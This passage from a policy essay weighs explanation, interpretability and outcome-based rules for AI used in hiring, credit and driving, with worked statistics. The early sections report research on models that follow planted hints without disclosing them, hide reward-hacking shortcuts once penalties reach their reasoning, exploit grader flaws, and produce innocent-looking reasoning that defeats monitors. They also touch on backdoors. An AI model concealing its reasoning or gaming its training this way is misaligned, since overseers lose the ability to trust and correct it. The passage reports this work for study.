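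Young also counted keywords that acknowledge a hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. He takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, though a short answer may just leave out most detail. Either way, the applicant would normally see only the final answer.

These percentages depend on how cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. More fundamentally, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and can mention a hint that the model didn't use. Checking whether an explanation mentions the hint may therefore make it seem less faithful than it is, or more.

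Tests that use planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for rationalised answers to ordinary comparison questions that contained no hint. It found them in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. But the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned planted hints only a quarter of the time, so a good record on ordinary questions does not guarantee that a model's explanation will mention an improper influence.

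How much an explanation reveals also depends on the difficulty of the task. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without saying so, but almost never did this when using the hint required a calculation. When a model needs to write out the steps, a reader can see them. This is encouraging for people who monitor AI systems for complicated schemes. It is less encouraging for hiring, because a preference for men's names requires no written steps and can influence a decision without appearing in the text.

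Training can make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26% over the same training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably to blame.

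This was one small run that did not produce a released model. Still, Chen and colleagues had found something similar. Models that learned in training to exploit flaws in their grading mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A regulator who penalised vendors for suspicious-looking reasoning could end up with reasoning that looks less suspicious but no better behaviour. Explanations can also be made to look innocent, and Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

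### What explanations do to the people who read them

Even a faithful explanation helps only if it leads to better decisions. In experiments Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

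Seeing how a model works can even distract people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, also in 2021, asked people to estimate the prices of flats with the help of a simple model. Those who could see its formula were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake.

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people solving difficult mazes relied less on wrong AI advice when the explanation let them verify the route quickly. By that standard, "the applicant has no driving licence" is a more useful explanation to a recruiter than "weak overall fit", because the recruiter can check it against the CV.

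People who use an AI tool in hiring may defer to it even when it is biased. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs alongside simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. The experiment tested recommendations rather than explanations, but it suggests that a persuasive explanation would meet little resistance.

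### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid these problems by studying the network itself, which would give an explanation of its internal workings instead of an imitation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does and testing it. This has succeeded on small networks. One had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers discovered that it used Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, rather than adding the numbers and going round the clock as a person would.

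Large networks are harder to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity across many units. A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes the network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list, and researchers hope that each pattern has a clear meaning. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one concept in the activity. A probe of the CV tool might detect each applicant's sex even after the vendor has deleted the names. Probes detect only correlations, so to learn whether sex affects the ranking, researchers would have to alter the part of the activity that represents sex and see whether the ranking changed.

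None of these methods can yet certify that a dangerous mechanism is absent. A probe finds only the concept that someone thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues say that current ways of dividing a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations, so a mechanism could be spread over several parts and look harmless in each. Researchers also test their descriptions on a limited set of inputs, so they may miss a mechanism that acts only in rare conditions. Ruling out a dangerous mechanism would require a reliable account of everything important that the network computes. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of its goals.

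Two leading teams have since stopped making such a full account their main aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the team as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on applying interpretability to current safety work, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of incidents.

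The need for such work is growing because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems.

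Defenders of interpretability reply that even partial insight is useful. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that it can rule out some hypotheses about why a model fails and so guide the search for a fix. They cite a safety audit of Claude in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. They also doubt that auditors who test only outputs can find every backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. This is a fair objection to relying on outcome tests to prove a system safe, since those tests also cover a limited set of inputs.

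Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. They also cite a benchmark showing that ordinary prompting and further training often steer language models better than interpretability methods do. Most of these methods also require direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, which the owners of the most powerful systems seldom give to outsiders.

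The CV tool's vendor has that access, but an outside auditor has it only if a contract or law provides it. If the auditor found that the network tracks applicants' sex, she would have good reason to compare how it ranks men and women, but she would need to make that comparison even if she found no sign of this.

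## What does it cost to allow only models simple enough to read?

If explanations of opaque models are unreliable, a regulator could require interpretable models instead. The CV tool might then be a short scorecard, and the applicant in 212th place could recompute her own score. The objection is that simple models make worse predictions. Researchers disagree about how much worse, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of data.

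### The case that it costs little

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that making a model interpretable often doesn't make it less accurate. She is mainly writing about structured data, meaning tables whose columns make sense to a person, such as age or years of experience. She writes that once analysts have prepared such data well, neural networks often do no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns' values into a probability.

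Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret program that uses more than 130 factors to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Rudin reports that three if-then rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predict new arrests equally well. The shorter model also gives staff fewer entries to mistype. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge who can read the rules can also see what they leave out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

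Readability can even make a model more accurate. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. But reading the results helped the team correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The vendor of a CV tool might similarly notice that its scorecard deducts ten points for a career break and investigate the reason.

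Vendors have little reason to look for readable models, because few customers would pay for three rules they could copy. Rudin sees policy as the only way around this problem. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions unless it is absolutely necessary, and suggests that it probably never is. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Short of a ban, a regulator could require vendors to build a readable model first and show how much the opaque one improves on it.

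### What recent comparisons found

On tabular data, the loss in performance can be negligible or large. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three opaque and three interpretable models on seven datasets using the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more members of each category with fewer false alarms. Logistic regression came within 0.015 of the best opaque model on one dataset but scored 0.358 against 0.974 on another. Decision trees lost between 0.016 and 0.190. The paper's own method, also called XNNTab, uses a sparse autoencoder to make a neural network readable. It came within 0.02 of the best opaque model, or slightly beat it, on six datasets and lost 0.064 on the seventh.

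A regulator who required "interpretable models" would therefore need to say which kind. A network that researchers have made readable is still harder to follow than a scorecard, and an applicant might learn little from it.

Making a model only partly readable seems to sacrifice less accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies a large model for tabular data so that each prediction is a combination of known cases with visible weights. Across 55 datasets, the best version was right 82.87% of the time, against 83.33% for the strongest opaque version of the same model, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the CV tool, this method could show which past applicants counted most towards a score, but not why the network rated them as similar to the new applicant.

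Requiring simple models can lengthen training as well as reduce accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models very compact took significantly longer to train.

These comparisons do not settle the question for images or free text. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into those systems too. For the CV tool, the evidence on tables applies if the vendor first converts each CV into columns such as years of experience. If a language model reads the whole text instead, that evidence is a weak guide to how much accuracy a scorecard would lose.

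### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, which they last revised in 2024, consider a third option, in which the regulator allows an opaque model but controls a simple summary of it. In their main application, a lender builds a model *f* that uses a person's credit file *x* to predict repayment. The outcome *y* is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not. The lender wants accurate predictions, so its utility is the negative of the average squared error:

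U<sub>lender</sub> = −E[(y − f(x))²]

The regulator also wants accuracy, but dislikes a gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants:

U<sub>regulator</sub> = −E[(y − f(x))²] − λ × (average majority score − average minority score)

The number λ sets how much accuracy she would give up to narrow the gap. She has three policies to choose from:

- **Simple models only.** The lender must use a weighted sum of a few variables. The regulator can read all of it and dictate every weight.
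- **A general-purpose summary.** The lender may use any model. The regulator approximates it with a weighted sum of the few variables that best capture its overall behaviour, and fixes the weights this sum must have.
- **A targeted summary.** The procedure is the same, but the regulator picks the variables that best reveal the suspected conflict. Here they are the ones that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority.

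The lender obeys the regulator on whatever the summary covers and decides the rest itself. Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring model that uses only two facts, whether an applicant has a degree and whether her CV has a gap. To compare the policies with invented numbers, suppose that half of applicants have a degree, a fifth have a gap, and the two are unrelated. The vendor's model adds 10 points for a degree and deducts 10 for a gap. The regulator agrees about the degree but wants a smaller deduction for the gap, because more women than men have one. She can look at only one of the two facts.

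The general-purpose summary covers the degree, which accounts for more of the variation in scores. The table shows the average squared distance between the resulting scores and those the regulator would choose.

| Policy | Regulator would deduct 8 for a gap | Regulator would deduct 2 for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model using only the degree | 10.24 | 0.64 |
| Any model, with a summary of how it treats degrees | 0.64 | 10.24 |
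| Any model, with a summary of how it treats gaps | 0 | 0 |

Looking at the right fact works better than either banning the gap from the model or looking at the wrong fact. The ban discards information that both sides value when the conflict is small, but it works better than looking at the wrong fact when the conflict is large.

The general condition compares two errors. Let f<sub>L</sub> be the lender's ideal model and f<sub>R</sub> the regulator's. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator if and only if

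min<sub>β</sub> E[(f<sub>L</sub> − f<sub>R</sub> − β·x<sub>S</sub>)²] < min<sub>b</sub> E[(f<sub>R</sub> − b·x<sub>T</sub>)²]

where x<sub>S</sub> stands for the variables in the summary and x<sub>T</sub> for those in the simple model. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is what the regulator loses by squeezing her own ideal model into a simple one. Full transparency wins when the left side is larger, which requires either a serious conflict that is hard to summarise or an ideal model that was nearly simple anyway.

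The condition covers disagreements about what the score should be. Sometimes the two sides differ only in which people they care about, as when a vendor trains a medical model on one population and a hospital treats another. A flexible model can then be right for every type of patient and serve both sides. A simple model has to trade accuracy on some types of patient for accuracy on others, and the best trade-off depends on which types are most common.

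### The test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tried the policies on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. The complex model, a set of boosted trees, added up the outputs of many small decision trees and used 518 variables. The simple model was a weighted sum of five variables. Each summary also used five. The simulated lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

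| Policy | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average scores (percentage points) | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| General-purpose summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

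The paper's introduction misleadingly reports that the simple model reduced the approval gap "by only 1.0 percentage points". In the results, the gap fell *to* 1.0 point when the regulator chose the weights and to 1.8 points when the lender did. Requiring a simple model therefore removed most of the gap, almost as much as the general-purpose summary did.

The targeted policy's main drawback was lower accuracy. The unregulated model explained 28% of the variation in repayment, compared with about 21% for the model under the targeted summary and about 12% for the regulator's simple model. The targeted policy clearly beats the simple model on both approvals and accuracy, but Blattner and colleagues understate the loss in predictive power when they call it small, because the policy left the lender with predictions about as good as those from a standard commercial credit score used alone.

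The targeted policy also did not remove the whole disparity. The approval gap was near zero at the 85% cut-off, but average scores still differed by four points, which could matter if the lender also used the scores to set interest rates.

The same data also lend some support to Rudin's view. A weighted sum of all 518 variables predicted almost as well as the boosted trees. It ranked a random repayer above a random defaulter 86.0% of the time, against 86.7% for the trees and 85.0% for one of the neural networks. Most of the loss therefore came from cutting the model to five variables rather than from using a simpler form. Still, nobody can take in a sum with 518 terms at a glance. The main results held with ten or twenty variables, but Blattner and colleagues did not test the short rule lists that Rudin favours.

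In a second test, the regulator worried about losses in a recession instead of fairness. Both summaries again gave her better results than a simple model, and they performed almost equally well, with a squared error in the bad economy of 0.1564 for the general-purpose summary and 0.1555 for the targeted one. Signs of past trouble with debt predict default in general and also identify the people most exposed to a downturn, so both summaries contained similar information. In the fairness test, the general-purpose summary had relied mostly on missed payments and debt collection, while the targeted one drew more on credit limits and card use.

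### A partial look at the model

This result counts against requiring every high-stakes model to be readable, because the regulator got fairer approvals and better predictions by allowing one that was not. But it doesn't justify ignoring how models work, since the regulator examined part of the model before the lender made any decisions. She knew which part to examine because she had a particular harm in mind. A general explanation of the CV tool, by contrast, might focus on degrees and experience, which drive most scores, and leave out career breaks.

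When the regulator knows which group each person belongs to, the best targeted summary is the gap between the groups' average scores. She sets the gap she will accept and does not restrict the rest of the model, so a targeted audit is almost the same as an outcome rule. The model's inner workings matter more when she cannot see group membership and must rely on variables that correlate with it.

The advantage of targeting depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the regulator knows what the lender wants and where their aims conflict. A summary aimed at sex discrimination could easily miss discrimination against disabled applicants. The regulator in the model also understands the data as well as the lender does, although Blattner and colleagues say their result on targeting extends to a regulator with only rough beliefs about the data.

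The model also assumes the lender is indifferent rather than hostile to minority applicants. The lender wants accurate predictions and has no reason to evade the summary. A firm that wanted to exclude a group could try to hide the discrimination in parts of its model that the summary misses.

The credit data are also limited because they show repayment only for people who received a card, and because the researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses. The researchers simulated both the lender and the regulator, so the test shows what the policies could achieve with perfect compliance rather than what an agency would achieve in practice.

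Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, develop the argument without retesting it. They call a requirement to use simple models rigid because the regulator sets it before anyone has seen the training data. Rules about results in use, by contrast, depend partly on luck, since a careful lender may suffer heavy defaults in a recession and a careless one may avoid them. Inspecting the finished model before use avoids both problems but can be expensive. They therefore suggest that a regulator with few resources might inspect a model only after bad results appear, although this would let some harm happen first.

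Such inspections need not make the model public. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) proposes that firms report significant disparities between groups only to regulators. It cites the US Census Bureau's secure data centres, where approved researchers work with sensitive records that the Bureau does not release. A similar arrangement would let an inspector study how the CV tool treats career breaks without revealing its formula to competitors or applicants.

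## How is an outcome rule for AI written and checked?

An auditor can compare how a CV tool treats men and women without knowing how the tool works. But she needs a rule that sets how large a difference is acceptable, and whoever drafts that rule has to decide six things.

| Choice | Some options | A possible answer for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome? | Shortlisting, job offers, later performance in the job | Shortlisting |
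| Measured on whom? | All applicants, only those who meet the basic requirements, invented test applicants | All applicants |
| Against what baseline? | Perfect equality, the average recruiter, the process the tool replaced | The sex with the higher shortlisting rate |
| Over what period? | One vacancy, a year, the life of one version of the tool | The past 12 months |
| Checked by whom? | The vendor, the employer, a hired auditor, a public agency | An independent auditor |
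| With what consequence? | Publication, an investigation, a duty to justify the gap, a fine, withdrawal | The employer must justify the gap |

Whether a tool passes often depends on the baseline. Suppose an employer's recruiters used to shortlist 20% of men and 12% of women, and the new tool shortlists 20% and 15%. The tool fails if the baseline is perfect equality, but banning it would bring back the recruiters, whose gap was wider. If the baseline is the recruiters' record, the regulator would be approving a process that still disadvantages women. The Swedish mammography trial compared AI with the process it would replace, which suits a decision about whether to switch. A regulator who also wants to end discrimination could require the tool to beat the old process now and close the remaining gap by a set date.

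The result also depends on which applicants the rule covers. Counting only those who meet the job's basic requirements hides the effect of a requirement that shuts out women for no good reason. Counting everyone who applies avoids this problem, but many unqualified applications from one group can then create a gap that the tool did not cause. Neither count includes women who saw the advertisement and never applied.

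The auditor must also know who belongs to which group. For race or disability, this means handling data that has special protection under EU law. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI lets providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. They also may not give other parties access to it, which could make an independent audit difficult.

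### Four-fifths, and the role of chance

The best-known numerical test for hiring comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group, and treats a result below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a sign of possible discrimination. If the CV tool shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, the calculation is:

impact ratio = 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75

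The tool falls below the guideline but would just satisfy a rule that allowed a gap of five percentage points. The choice between a ratio and a difference can therefore determine whether a tool passes.

Neither measure takes account of chance. A standard check is to divide the gap by the amount it would typically vary if the tool treated both groups alike. With *n* applicants in each group and an overall shortlisting rate of 17.5%, that gives:

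z = (0.20 − 0.15) ÷ √(0.175 × 0.825 × 2/n)

Statisticians usually treat a z-score above 1.96 as a sign of more than chance, because an even-handed tool would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

| Applicants in each group | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio | z | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 35% |
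| 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 0.85 | 5.5 | Less than 1 in 10 million |

The top two rows have the same ratio, but only the larger sample is good evidence against the tool. In the bottom row, the tool passes the four-fifths test although the gap is almost certainly real, and at that scale 300 women miss out on a place because of it. Small samples also cause false alarms. A tool equally likely to select men and women would fall below 0.80 for one sex or the other more than 40% of the time with 100 applicants in each group, but about 2% of the time with 1,000 in each.

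The employer with 400 applicants and 30 places on the shortlist therefore cannot learn much from a single vacancy. If half the applicants are women and the tool picks 17 men and 13 women, the ratio is 0.76 but z is only about 0.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between selection rates of 20% and 15%, an auditor needs about 900 applicants in each group. The auditor could combine many vacancies, or many employers that use the same tool, but a combined figure can hide one employer whose settings are much worse than the rest.

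Because of this uncertainty, a ratio should trigger a product's automatic removal from the market only if the sample is large enough to rule out chance. Many false alarms are tolerable if the ratio only prompts an investigator to look further.

### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

A tool can also pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another, however many applicants there are. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs that require a licence, which 400 of the men and 200 of the women have. The versions of the tool below differ only in the pass mark for women. In each version, 260 men reach the shortlist, of whom 200 are qualified.

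| Version | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio | Qualified applicants who reach the shortlist (men / women) | Shortlisted applicants who are qualified (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for the qualified | 180, of whom 100 qualified | 0.69 | 50% / 50% | 77% / 56% |
| Equal shortlisting rates | 260, of whom 130 qualified | 1.00 | 50% / 65% | 77% / 50% |
| Equally reliable shortlists | 78, of whom 60 qualified | 0.30 | 50% / 30% | 77% / 77% |

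A qualified woman would probably prefer one of the first two versions. A recruiter who wants a place on the shortlist to mean the same thing for everyone might prefer the last, although it turns away most of the qualified women. Better engineering cannot remove the conflict, because the measures are tied together:

share of the shortlist that is qualified = (share of qualified people shortlisted × share of the group that is qualified) ÷ shortlisting rate

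If the share of qualified people differs between men and women, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ. People can also dispute what "qualified" means, since past hiring decisions or managers' ratings may be biased.

Choosing between these measures means deciding whose interests count for more. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, object to leaving this decision to private standards bodies, whose technical committees consist mostly of industry experts. They criticise an international standard on bias in AI for treating discrimination as a matter of statistical metrics, although courts and specialised regulators have long weighed statistics as one part of a legal case.

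US employment law uses the ratio in that more modest way. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a practice has a "disparate impact" if it disadvantages one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that this makes Title VII well suited to AI, because any screening device can be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

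### The guideline loses its federal backing

The EEOC has since abandoned the four-fifths guideline. A 2025 executive order led the agency to drop disparate impact from its enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the 1978 guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII because they put too much emphasis on traits such as race at the outset of employment decisions. The federal government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*).

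On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports. The agency had projected in its agenda that the change would take effect in January 2027 without altering how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

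The vote left in place the law on disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, and SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes a lawyer who notes that private plaintiffs can still sue. American employers therefore still have reason to calculate the ratio, but the main federal agency for job discrimination will not check it.

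Plaintiffs may also find evidence harder to get. On the same day, the EEOC scrapped a rule dating from 1966, under which large employers had to file annual reports that broke down their staff by sex, race and ethnicity. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the reports encouraged employers to discriminate against white people and men, and that investigators can still demand data by subpoena. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The reports counted employees rather than applicants, so nobody could have calculated the CV tool's impact ratio from them, but investigators used them to decide which employers to examine.

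### How much driving proves a car safe?

Hiring tools produce outcomes by the thousand, but the worst harms from other AI systems are rare. If a harm occurs with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ about 3/p

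Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it was no worse, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation assumes that the cars do not change, but developers update their software constantly.

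Common harms are far easier to test. Kalra and Paddock put injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. A drafter who cannot wait for evidence about deaths can use injuries instead, but she has to assume that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is strong evidence on injuries, but 270 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold for deaths even if none had involved a fatal crash.

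The national death rate covers country roads, motorways and drunk drivers, so it is a poor baseline for city taxis, and Waymo was right to look for a closer match. But a company that chooses its own comparison can choose a flattering one, so a rule based on such figures should specify the comparison in advance.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The cars could still carry passengers on city streets. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so the incidents would not have counted under a rule that measured only injuries. The state acted on dangerous conduct, which can be seen long before enough people have been hurt to establish an injury rate.

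The ban is compatible with the 82% figure, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle one unusual situation badly. A sensible outcome rule for cars would therefore combine a statistical standard with a short list of events, such as ignoring a police roadblock, that trigger an investigation the first time they happen.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried to check hiring tools by their outcomes through Local Law 144, which it has enforced since 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), auditors calculate an impact ratio for each category of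 sex and race. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*, they also test combinations of sex and race, and fines range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 a day.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.40 complies if it publishes that figure. The law relies on embarrassment or lawsuits to improve outcomes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors largely decide for themselves how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audits cover only race and sex, so they can miss a tool that rejects disabled or older applicants.

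Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that a search of 391 employers' websites found audits from only 18. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits and about 2% of the Fortune 500.

Those figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that the law covers a tool only if the tool plays the predominant role in the decision. An employer who lets software rank 400 CVs and then reads the top 30 could argue that a human makes the decision. That argument is hard to accept for the 370 people whose CVs nobody reads, including the applicant ranked 212th. An outsider who finds no audit on the employer's website cannot tell whether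 the employer is exempt, mistaken or breaking the law.

The city's enforcement did little to find out. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* lists some of the findings:

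- City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.
- The city had received two complaints in two years.
- When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, only three reached the right place.

The shortage of complaints is not reassuring, because applicants cannot report a missing audit if they don't know that software screened them. They often don't know, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive reviews.

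This experience is stronger evidence against the law's design than against outcome tests in general. A regulator would do better to define the covered tools by their effect, for example as any software that determines which CVs a person reads, and to require employers to register them. It could then identify missing audits without relying on complaints.

### A ban that also tests precautions

The EU's newest outcome rule bans "nudification" systems, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The Digital Omnibus on AI added these systems, and those that generate child sexual abuse material, to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

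The simplest outcome rule would forbid any system that ever produces such an image. That would outlaw many general image generators, since a determined user can sometimes defeat good safeguards. A simple rule about precautions would require a filter, and a provider could satisfy it with a filter that hardly worked. The European Union combined the two approaches. A provider may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. If that is not the purpose, the ban applies only when both of these conditions hold:

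- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The outcome test covers what users can readily get the system to produce, even if nobody has done so yet. A regulator can therefore act before there is a victim. "Reproducible" presumably excludes an image that nobody can generate again, although the law does not specify how often an output must recur.

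The test of precautions also depends partly on outcomes. The law's preamble lists possible measures, such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A provider must show that its safeguards work, but the product can still be legal if they sometimes fail. If users find a way around them, the provider must take reasonable corrective action.

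The ban covers deployers only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that generates such an image by accident does not break this rule, even if the provider should have installed better safeguards. The provider therefore remains responsible for the product's weaknesses, which it can fix.

To check a general image generator, a regulator could have testers try 1,000 varied prompts of the kind that abusers use. If none produced a forbidden image, the formula above would put the failure rate for such prompts below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million similar attempts by users could still produce up to 30,000 forbidden images. Abusers also share prompts that work, so the real rate could rise quickly after release. The regulator would have to decide whether 0.3% was a sufficient reduction, because the law sets no number.

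Testing whether an AI system will generate child sexual abuse material poses another problem, because a successful test creates the material. The preamble therefore exempts legitimate evaluation of a system's compliance where national law provides a suitable defence.

A similar rule might ban the sale of the CV tool if it foreseeably and repeatedly disadvantaged women and the vendor had no adequate measures to prevent and correct this. A vendor would not break the rule because of one unlucky month, but would need more than a fairness policy that changed nothing. However, vendors would have less certainty than under a fixed ratio, and regulators would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether the measures were adequate.

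### Private regulators with public targets

Few public agencies have that knowledge. Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, set out to solve this problem. They criticise the AI Act, then a proposal, for requiring firms to manage risks without specifying which risks are acceptable. They also doubt that governments can write the technical rules themselves.

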